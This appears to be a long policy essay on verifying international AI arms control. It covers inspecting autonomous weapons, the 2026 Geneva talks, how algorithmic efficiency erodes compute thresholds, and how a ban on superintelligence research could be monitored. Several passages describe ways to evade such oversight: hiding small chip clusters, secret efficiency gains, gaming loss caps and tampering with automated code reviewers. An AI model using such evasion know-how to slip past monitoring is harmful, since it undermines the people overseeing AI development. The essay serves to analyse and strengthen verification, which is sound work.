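Daley thinks negotiators could slow the loop without breaking it. One proposal, "filterability", is to design monitoring that separates proof of compliance from everything else and to let the inspected state check what it has given away. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this extra information in six narrow verification tasks. Preventing leaks under a treaty would be much harder, because a determined government could combine the monitoring records with years of other intelligence. Daley also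 wants scientists from both sides to test monitoring systems before governments commit themselves to positions. An international group of experts did similar work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades.

### What public availability adds

Inspectors also have to assume that software can change after they leave. Building another missile takes a factory, materials and time, but turning a human-operated drone into an autonomous one may take only an update, which a state can install on thousands of drones at once. If a public model provides most of the new ability, the state doesn't need a secret development programme that a spy might discover.

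Inspectors cannot usefully count copies of software. Under a missile treaty, they can watch a crew cut up a missile and subtract one from the total, but watching someone delete a file doesn't show whether other copies exist. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody knows how many people have them. A state can also truthfully declare that it has the model without disclosing how it uses it.

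Withholding a model does not keep others from getting similar capabilities for long. Lamberth and Scharre noted in 2023 that open versions of two leading OpenAI models had appeared after 14 and 15 months, and that Meta's first LLaMA model had leaked soon after its limited release. Open models now trail closed ones in general ability by a few months on most measures. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so limits on large training runs do little to control a model that is already public.

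An agreement on such software would have to include many more parties than Cold War arms control, much of which the United States and the Soviet Union could settle between themselves. The more widely a weapon spreads, the more governments have to agree, and with software some of the important parties are companies, volunteer programmers or armed groups. A treaty might tolerate many small groups with a few self-guiding drones if it could still prevent large armies from building millions. But an army might refuse to give up a weapon that its smaller enemies could assemble from hobby parts and free code.

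Public availability does help inspectors in one way. Vaynman points out that commercial satellite pictures have made the locations of many bases public, so a state loses little by letting inspectors visit them. Similarly, the owner of a drone that uses a public autopilot and a public image-recognition model could show inspectors that code without giving anything away. The secrets would be in the battlefield images used for extra training, the settings and the links between components. A state would probably still guard these closely, since they show how well the weapon works and how to defeat it.

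### How inspectors might check an autonomous weapon

Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* offers a way to inspect a weapon without seeing all its software. A drone has many subsystems for jobs such as navigation, communication and firing. To confirm that a human approves every attack, inspectors may need to examine only the firing system and the path by which it receives orders.

The drone's owner would open those parts to inspectors and keep the rest closed. Inspectors would assume that any closed part might contain AI, so they would trace the command to fire back to its source. The drone would pass only if the command could come solely from a human operator through an open channel. A small checkpoint program could enforce the separation, for example by letting a closed navigation system send the target's position but blocking any order to shoot from that system.

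Inspectors could also look for AI chips in the firing system, which would reveal less than reading its code. But ordinary processors can also run AI and may be fast enough for a small drone, so this check works better for large, complex weapons.

To detect later changes, inspectors could record a cryptographic hash of the approved code. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces the Book of Genesis to 64 characters, and changing one letter would produce a completely different string. Nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the code, so inspectors could keep the string without learning any secrets. On a later visit they would hash the code again, and a different string would show that the code had changed. Finding different code with the same hash by trial and error would take around 10⁷⁷ attempts.

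The mathematics of this scheme is more reliable than the hardware or the people. A hash shows that code has changed but not whether the change was harmless, and armed forces update software often. Inspectors would also need to know that the drone was running the code they had hashed, and that no drones with different code were stored elsewhere. A device that checked the code continuously could help cover the time between visits, but Lamberth and Scharre warn that a routine update just before a conflict could then set off an alarm and make the crisis worse. Mittelsteadt admits that many existing weapons have parts too interconnected to divide in this way, so armed forces would have to design new ones with inspection in mind.

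States could avoid the need to inspect software by limiting something visible. If they feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles instead of requiring checks on which ones carried nuclear warheads. A ban on all small armed drones would be much easier to verify, but states would have to give up weapons they don't object to. After the war in Ukraine, few armies are likely to accept such a ban.

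States could also regulate how weapons behave, for example by limiting how close an autonomous warship may come to other vessels. Other navies could check compliance by watching the ship, without inspecting its software. This would not work for hidden uses, such as AI that advises commanders on nuclear weapons, and a software update could change a ship's behaviour overnight.

### The November 2026 decision on autonomous weapons

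The 128 states that belong to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took a small step towards rules of this kind at a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that they agreed to start developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) gives 2028 as the target date for regulation, but notes that the agreement leaves open whether any rules will be legally binding.

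Many states had wanted more. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision that the other 127 support. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, describes an all-night session that failed to overcome Russian resistance. CNA also names the United States and Israel as opponents.

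Inspections may not have been the main obstacle. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) says the reluctant states already have the technology, and states generally resist limits on weapons they expect to be useful. A government that wants autonomous weapons will oppose a ban even if inspectors could verify it perfectly, so the Geneva result only weakly supports Vaynman and Volpe's theory. It is better evidence of how much harder negotiations become when many governments must agree.

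In 1995, members of the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, which were then a new weapon. They banned the intended use rather than limiting laser power, which would have affected many legitimate devices. Lamberth and Scharre judged in 2023 that the ban had held. But blinding lasers offered armies little they could not achieve in other ways, while autonomous drones may work when an enemy jams the link to their pilots.

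### Whether AI arms control is worth attempting

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States should not pursue AI arms control. They expect China to sign an agreement, secretly break it and benefit while American courts make American companies comply. They also think a slowdown would help China catch up in advanced chips and models, where it is behind. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which other governments knew about but did not punish, and a long record of Soviet violations. They think the United States should instead deny China and its allies chips, manufacturing tools and expertise, and develop its own AI as fast as possible.

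Dodge and Hochberg's case against verification is close to Vaynman and Volpe's. They argue that the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and that an inspector would find nothing different in the building. Anthropic's Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section containing this argument, as they disclose. But they go further than Vaynman and Volpe and claim that chips, weights and engineers are all unsuitable for inspections or limits. This is hard to reconcile with their support for export controls. If the United States can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, inspectors could probably track some of them too. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that current controls leak, and they want stricter enforcement. Export controls also cannot recover methods and weights that are already public.

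Their warning about one-sided compliance deserves more weight, although history offers some reassurance. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that when one side violated the laws of war, the other almost always responded in kind. Democracies were somewhat slower to abandon their commitments. A side that cheats can therefore gain an advantage, but it seldom lasts a whole war. How much that matters for AI depends on how quickly the other side notices the violation and whether a short lead can become permanent.

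Lamberth and Scharre conclude that controlling AI would be "difficult but not impossible in all circumstances". They reject a ban on all military AI as unworkable and look for particular uses that states fear more than they value. The wording of any rule would matter. Before the First World War, states banned projectiles that spread poison gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which the ban technically allowed. A rule written around today's AI methods could become outdated in the same way, and probably sooner.

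Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are more cautious about what is possible now. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. They describe how inspectors enforced a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for determining whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Researchers are trying to understand how these systems work internally, but their methods do not yet give results that experts on all sides would accept.

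Fujimoto and Benz therefore call for joint research by AI scientists and arms control specialists, and suggest that it may be too early for formal limits. Until then, states could use confidence-building measures, such as telling one another about their military AI research. These measures need less verification because they do not cap what anyone may build, but they also restrain states less.

Vaynman and Volpe also suggest regulating how states use technologies in the dead zone, without restricting possession. Governments could agree, for example, not to use AI to attack one another's hospitals or nuclear command systems. They would not need to inspect software, though they would still have to work out who was responsible for an attack. The main drawback is that a state would usually discover a violation only after the damage was done.

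## How better algorithms weaken limits on computing power

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI would monitor the chips used to train models, to avoid having to inspect software. Inspectors can count chips, few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a large cluster needs a big building and a great deal of electricity. None of this is true of algorithms, which an engineer can send by email. But algorithms determine how much a model learns from a given amount of compute, so a limit on chips restricts AI less as algorithms improve.

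### How inspectors would monitor chips

A typical agreement would set an amount of training compute above which developers must declare a run, accept monitoring or not train at all. Some laws already use such thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶.

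Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They chose that scale so that inspectors could oversee the most capable models without intruding on smaller users. Inspectors would check that developers had described their declared runs truthfully and look for undeclared runs in both known and hidden data centres.

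Governments could check compliance using six kinds of evidence. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips did, separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips, and others could measure the power the chips drew. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start using these three soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal workforce. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

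Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors could rule out a large training run:

1. They locate the chips, by following them from the factory and counting them in data centres. This is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow.
2. They exclude sites that could not support a large run.
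3. Each remaining site keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors check it, for example by repeating some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust.
4. The site then shows that the chip-hours it has not accounted for are too few for a forbidden run.

Inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with fast links inside it and a slow link to the outside could still run a model for users, but could not efficiently join other groups to train a large one. This matters because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. A state could combine several data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

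### The arithmetic of a shrinking training run

Suppose that a capability takes C operations to train today and that algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor g each year. Then:

operations needed after t years = C ÷ gᵗ

Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 90 days, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Each chip contributes:

4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 days × 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

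The run therefore needs about 32,000 chips. If g is 3, the same capability needs a twenty-seventh as much compute after three years, so about 1,200 chips would be enough. A developer willing to let the run take a year instead of 90 days could use about 300.

Smaller clusters are easier to hide. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 32,000 chips need about 45 megawatts, while 1,200 need less than 2 megawatts, an amount a large office building might use.

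The registers would also have to become more accurate. Suppose a site with 32,000 chips can account for 95% of its computing. The missing 5% equals 1,600 chips working full time, which is far too few for the forbidden run today but would be more than enough in three years.

A developer can also benefit from better algorithms without cheating. After three years, a run just below 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods. Daley points out that a compliant run could therefore produce the outcome the threshold was meant to prevent.

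### How fast efficiency is rising

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate of g by pooling four earlier ones. Its central rate is 0.92 on a natural logarithmic scale, so g is about 2.5 (e^0.92), and the example would need about 2,000 chips after three years. But the plausible range for g is 1.5 to 7.5, which would put the number of chips anywhere from about 9,100 down to 75. The estimate also relies most on the compute needed to run a model, which may not fall at the same rate as the compute needed to train one.

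Other estimates of the yearly gain vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold, based on a 2024 study, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 6-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked directly for models that matched older ones with less compute. It found yearly gains from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but calls this method quite unreliable.

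| Estimate | Yearly gain (g) | Chips needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, low end | 1.52 | 9,100 |
| Tadepalli, central | 2.51 | 2,000 |
| Example above | 3 | 1,200 |
| Estimate cited in *From AGI to ASI* | 6 | 150 |
| Tadepalli, high end | 7.54 | 75 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10 | 32 |

The table holds chip performance constant. Faster chips would reduce the numbers further, although inspectors who track chips would at least know about the new ones.

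A treaty that works under the conditions in the top row of this table might be useless within three years under those in the bottom row, and negotiators do not know which row matches their situation.

### Published gains and secret gains

When researchers publish a better method, every party to an agreement can use it, and inspectors can read the paper and adjust their estimates. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured such gains by taking a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and training small models on different combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

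At that rate the example would still need about 4,800 chips after three years. But the experiment used very small models, which benefit more from carefully chosen data than large ones do. It also captures little of the benefit of methods that mainly keep very large training runs from breaking down.

Only the holder of a secret method benefits from it. Suppose inspectors think a forbidden training run needs 1,200 chips, but one state has an unpublished method that is four times as efficient. That state needs only 300 chips, and counting them more carefully would not reveal the method. Inspectors might also miss the research behind it, since many useful ideas have come from experiments that fit on a single server.

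Nobody outside the leading companies knows how large their secret gains are. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) mentions rumours of tenfold efficiency gains in a year. That figure probably measures something different from Patel and Han's 1.9, so the gap between them does not show how much companies are hiding.

A cap on training could also cause unused methods to pile up, because companies would still have a reason to look for better algorithms even if they could not yet use them in a larger model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that others could steal these methods, or that a company could apply them all at once if it broke the agreement or the cap ended. They still favour a cap because a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare.

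### The sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining

A recent disclosure by OpenAI shows how little outsiders may know about a developer's progress. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = average of −log(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. "Perplexity" is the same measure on a different scale.

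METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) compared 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

The public learned of the change about nine months after it began, and only because OpenAI chose to publish the data. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, released his company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. A treaty could require such reports, but inspectors would then have to verify them.

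The sevenfold change does not mean that g has risen sevenfold, because loss falls when a developer uses more compute, better data or better algorithms, and inspectors could detect the extra compute. The forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power together. If so, some of the recent speed is catching up and may not last, and the episode would be a real example of the sudden release of stored progress that Larsen and colleagues fear.

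The measurements could also be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. Even so, a company's efficiency could change sharply between treaty reviews, and a formula with a constant g would not reflect the change.

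### Why small clusters may gain less

The formula also assumes that better algorithms help large and small developers equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that they do not. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out why.

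Researchers removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Including published estimates for other improvements, such as better datasets, still gave a total reduction of less than a factor of 100.

The researchers then trained models of many sizes, some using the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and others using its main predecessor, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. When the researchers extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the total gain was 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

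A group with few chips would therefore gain less from the same published papers. It might also overlook a valuable method, because some methods look unimpressive in small tests. A limit on compute might even reduce g, since developers could no longer keep training the larger models that benefit from new methods.

This result is encouraging for arms control, but it is more reassuring about a university laboratory or a small criminal group than about a state. The small runs in the study used around 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP, while a hidden cluster of 1,200 chips would perform about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. That is nearly 300 times as much as the 2023 runs for which the researchers calculated the gain of 3,360, so a state with such a cluster would probably get most of the benefit of the methods known in 2023. The result also depends on a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters,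 and it leaves out everything discovered since 2023.

Davidson expects the correction for scale to be modest if companies measure their progress every few months, as they probably do. In an invented example, a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP with the previous year's methods, a 3.3-fold gain. If the company had kept to the previous year's compute of 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. A 2.5-fold gain each year would still reduce the number of chips needed by a factor of about 16 over three years.

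Negotiators would also have to choose what to measure progress against. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that successively larger mixture-of-experts models appear to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but have a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer. Estimating g against an old method could therefore make a threshold fall faster than it needs to.

### Capability added after pretraining

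Developers can also improve a model without a new training run by giving it more compute when someone uses it, as they do with reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models cost much more to run. Daley concludes that training compute will not remain a good proxy for capability forever, and that inspectors will have to change what they monitor as the technology changes.

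*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning, which a compute threshold would count only if it covered all training rather than pretraining alone.

The effects of better algorithms and more computing power are hard to separate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around when reasoning models appeared. But in the same months, developers were also increasing reinforcement learning and the computing power used to run models. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

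Using more compute on each question still requires chips, so a state with a small hidden cluster could not run many copies of a model for long. Declared data centres are a bigger problem for inspectors because they run models for customers all day, and a long calculation for a weapons programme could look much like one for a drug company. The slow connections that Scher and Thiergart propose would not help, because they are meant to let chips keep running models.

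### Lowering the threshold over time

The obvious reply is to lower the threshold as efficiency improves:

threshold after t years = original threshold ÷ gᵗ

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that is lowered to match would fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years. Lowering it would stop developers from using better methods to exceed the original capability limit with a permitted training run.

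But the falling threshold would soon cover developers who were far below it when the agreement began. DeepSeek-V3.2, at an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would exceed it before the end of the third year. A university or medical company training a model of that size would have to keep registers, admit inspectors and perhaps wait for permission, even if its model had no military value. Each new inspection would also involve the trade-off between transparency and security, at sites unrelated to the agreement's purpose.

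A threshold equivalent to 1,200 chips is already below the scale that Baker and colleagues had in mind. If g stayed at 3, a single eight-chip server could handle the original run after about seven and a half years. A forecast that long deserves little weight, but inspectors could not visit every office that had such a server.

Choosing the wrong g would make the rule either needlessly strict or ineffective. If negotiators assumed a g of 3 and the true figure was 6, a developer could reach the forbidden capability after three years with an eighth of the permitted compute. Negotiators could revise g as new papers appeared, but could not adjust it for secret methods.

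Pachocki proposes common limits based on loss, along with other measurements. A cap on loss would not loosen as algorithms improved, because it applies to the result of pretraining, however much compute it used. But it would miss gains from reinforcement learning, and developers could manipulate it. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity, a measure calculated from loss, would be infinite because it gives no probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors could catch this trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the company's training algorithms and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. They would still have to track chips, since they cannot measure the loss of a model they do not know about.

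A fixed compute threshold would at least gain time. At Tadepalli's central rate, almost four years would pass before the run in the example needed only 1,000 chips instead of 32,000. Larsen and colleagues would limit research on pretraining algorithms as well as training runs.

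## Verifying a ban on AI research

A limit on chips gets weaker as algorithms improve, so some authors want governments to restrict algorithm research as well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete draft treaty that would do both, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and advocate a halt. They believe developers are not on track to control superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty. MIRI staff have also written much of the research on how to verify such a ban, and few outsiders have tested their assumptions.

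### Why restrict research as well as chips

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitored those above 10²². Members would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored data centres.

Members would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose models, ways of training outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could legally fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

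One danger is steady progress, which Scher and colleagues put at a threefold gain in efficiency each year. Suppose that a legal, unmonitored group of 16 H100s sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on each chip. In a year it performs:

16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 365 days × 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

That is a fifth of the banned amount. If efficiency tripled every year, in about 18 months the same group could start a year-long run that matched what 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today. Small runs may gain less than this from new methods, as Gundlach and colleagues found, and a 10²⁴ run is already well below the frontier. But the gap would keep closing as long as the research continued.

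Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues find these especially concerning because inspectors might have little warning. By one estimate, the transformer alone reduced the computing needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of gains. An approach unrelated to today's neural networks might need so little computing that counting chips would be pointless.

### Possible violators and 28 mechanisms

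In June 2026 Scher followed the draft with a paper on how inspectors could verify compliance with its research restrictions. It considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a covert project with strong security and secret data centres. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, known to inspectors and generally law-abiding, might continue work it should have stopped. Academics or small groups might continue their research out of conviction, though they would probably make slow progress unless they found a new approach.

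The paper lists 28 mechanisms in four groups:

| Purpose | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, pre-publication review |
| Checking how declared chips are used | 5 | Reviewing training runs, screening what models are asked to do |
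| Keeping models and knowledge from spreading | 3 | Securing unpublished algorithms and data |

Scher ranked the mechanisms within each group by informally judging their costs and benefits. Five of the mechanisms, such as public statements by leaders that violations are serious offences, are not verification in the usual sense.

### Finding secret projects

Whistleblowers can report hidden chips, undeclared training runs or banned research that they see at work. Under the draft, employees, contractors, suppliers and officials could report anonymously to the technical body. Members would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Scher models the rewards on a programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2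 billion since 2010.

The comparison is imperfect because the commission's informants report companies to a regulator, whereas someone inside a secret state project would be reporting a government to its rivals. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that paying for such reports could look like paying citizens to betray their country. Whistleblowing also depends on someone wanting to talk. An Iraqi defector helped expose the calutrons, but only about a decade after the programme began, and in a small team of committed people, no one might ever defect.

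Intelligence agencies would search for the same projects from outside. They could intercept communications, look for unusual hiring or chip rentals, and talk to people close to likely participants. Baker and colleagues add that infrared satellite images and suppliers' records could reveal hidden data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. The nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START set a strong precedent by authorising each side to use its own satellites and sensors and forbidding the other to interfere. The draft adopts the same rule. Its technical body would also pass everything it learned to the US and Chinese governments so that each could reach its own conclusions.

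The main weakness of verification is that AI research leaves few physical traces. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

People may be easier to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. They counted 2,708 contributors named in the papers and announcements for six models, then allowed for companies that publish no such lists. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a government would find it hard to recruit many of the best researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Inspectors would therefore benefit from the custom of naming everyone who worked on a model, a kind of openness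 that has little to do with algorithms.

Inspectors could also interview researchers, as they can interview staff at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the draft allows a researcher's home government to oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, so a scientist who knew of a secret government project might have to describe it in front of officials from that government.

If suspicion remained, members could request a short-notice inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, but none has ever used it. Under the draft, a government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but an executive council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites.

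### Checking known laboratories

At a declared laboratory, inspectors know where the research happens but have far more code to check than they can read. In automated code review, an AI system would read the laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to the inspectors. This would ease the trade-off between transparency and security, because the inspectors would not see the rest. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws. But inspectors would need to know that the system had reviewed all the relevant code, that it could recognise banned research, and that nobody had manipulated it. Scher also suggests resident auditors, like the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

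Under pre-publication review, researchers in supervised fields would send their papers to the treaty authorities, who would check them for banned work before release. American law already allows the government to restrict the publication of nuclear weapons designs and some patent applications. The review could catch accidental violations and keep a powerful method from spreading, but it would reveal little about people who never intended to publish. It would also disrupt a field in which researchers often develop code in public. Intelligence analysts learn from published papers, so each paper withheld would also leave other governments with less information about AI research.

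Inspectors could detect some secret research by checking training runs in monitored data centres. Operators would submit their training code, and inspectors or their software would compare its methods with an approved list. An unfamiliar method that improved general-purpose models would suggest that someone had done banned research. Scher considers this check especially valuable because a secret group with few chips would want to use larger, monitored clusters to scale up its discoveries. Inspectors would use the published literature to judge whether a method was familiar.

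Scher names no precedent for this check. The closest precedent may be START I, a 1991 nuclear treaty under which Washington and Moscow shared almost all the flight data from their missile tests. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight verification proposals, distinguishes approval of runs in advance from audits of declared runs, which catch false declarations afterwards. The timing would matter because an audit might prove a violation only after the forbidden model existed. Neither method would catch a group that discovered a technique and used it entirely on hidden chips.

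### How much computing an innovation takes

How serious that gap is depends on how many chips researchers need to discover something useful. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the total operations in the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, and the combined speed of the chips used. The inventors of the transformer, for example, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

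About half of the innovations would have been possible on eight H100s, and about half with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, roughly 10²¹ FLOP. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Eight H100s are half of what the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

The result is less certain for recent work. Barnett found hardware speeds for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and for none of the eight from 2024. All eight took more than 10²¹ FLOP, and seven took more than 60 times that amount. The innovations that needed little computing are therefore mostly older. Among those that needed a significant amount, total computing grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, which would give inspectors a better chance of noticing the work.

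The method could also underestimate or overestimate the computing power that research needs. Papers rarely report failed experiments or later tests at larger scale, so the true amount used was higher. But researchers who were short of chips could plan their experiments more carefully, run a small cluster for longer or look for different innovations. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours, on better chips, to train a Llama 3.1 model that performed no better, though some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. Barnett's catalogue also leaves out closed models and everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

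### When AI systems do the research

Until now, a secret project has needed both chips and rare experts, so inspectors could look for either. But AI companies are automating their research, and Scher expects AI systems to do much of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

Copies of a model are much harder to find than people, who have employers, salaries and colleagues. Barnett writes in the 2026 paper that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also creates many copies of the weights on different machines, which makes deletion even harder to prove. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem in verifying a research ban, and automation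 makes that problem worse.

Inspectors could monitor AI systems that do research far more closely than human researchers. On declared chips, software could screen every request to a model and everything the model wrote, much as companies already screen for attempts to make biological weapons. Few democracies would accept such monitoring of human scientists. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the free-speech protection in the US Constitution probably does not cover a language model as a speaker. It probably does cover what a person writes with a model's help. The legal case for monitoring is therefore strongest when AI works alone, and a scientist who uses a model as an assistant could still object on free-speech grounds.

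Scher would also try to keep such models from being built. A treaty might, for example, limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require low scores on tests of AI research ability. These rules would not affect models already in circulation. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that members could keep using existing models because these did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research much, but that condition becomes harder to meet the longer governments wait.

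### Objections to restricting research

American courts would probably treat a power to classify AI research as a "prior restraint", a government ban on speech before publication. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Academic research would have the strongest protection, according to Mark and Scher, and the government might have to convince a court that AI beyond human control posed such a threat. This would be hard to show for a single paper on training methods if the danger depended on years of further work by other people.

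Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as a necessity. They argue that if AI capability comes from both computing and algorithms, limiting only one still lets capability grow through the other. They would also keep the ban narrow enough to spare most applied science. Someone who doubts that a halt is justified has little reason to accept this argument, because it assumes that a halt is needed.

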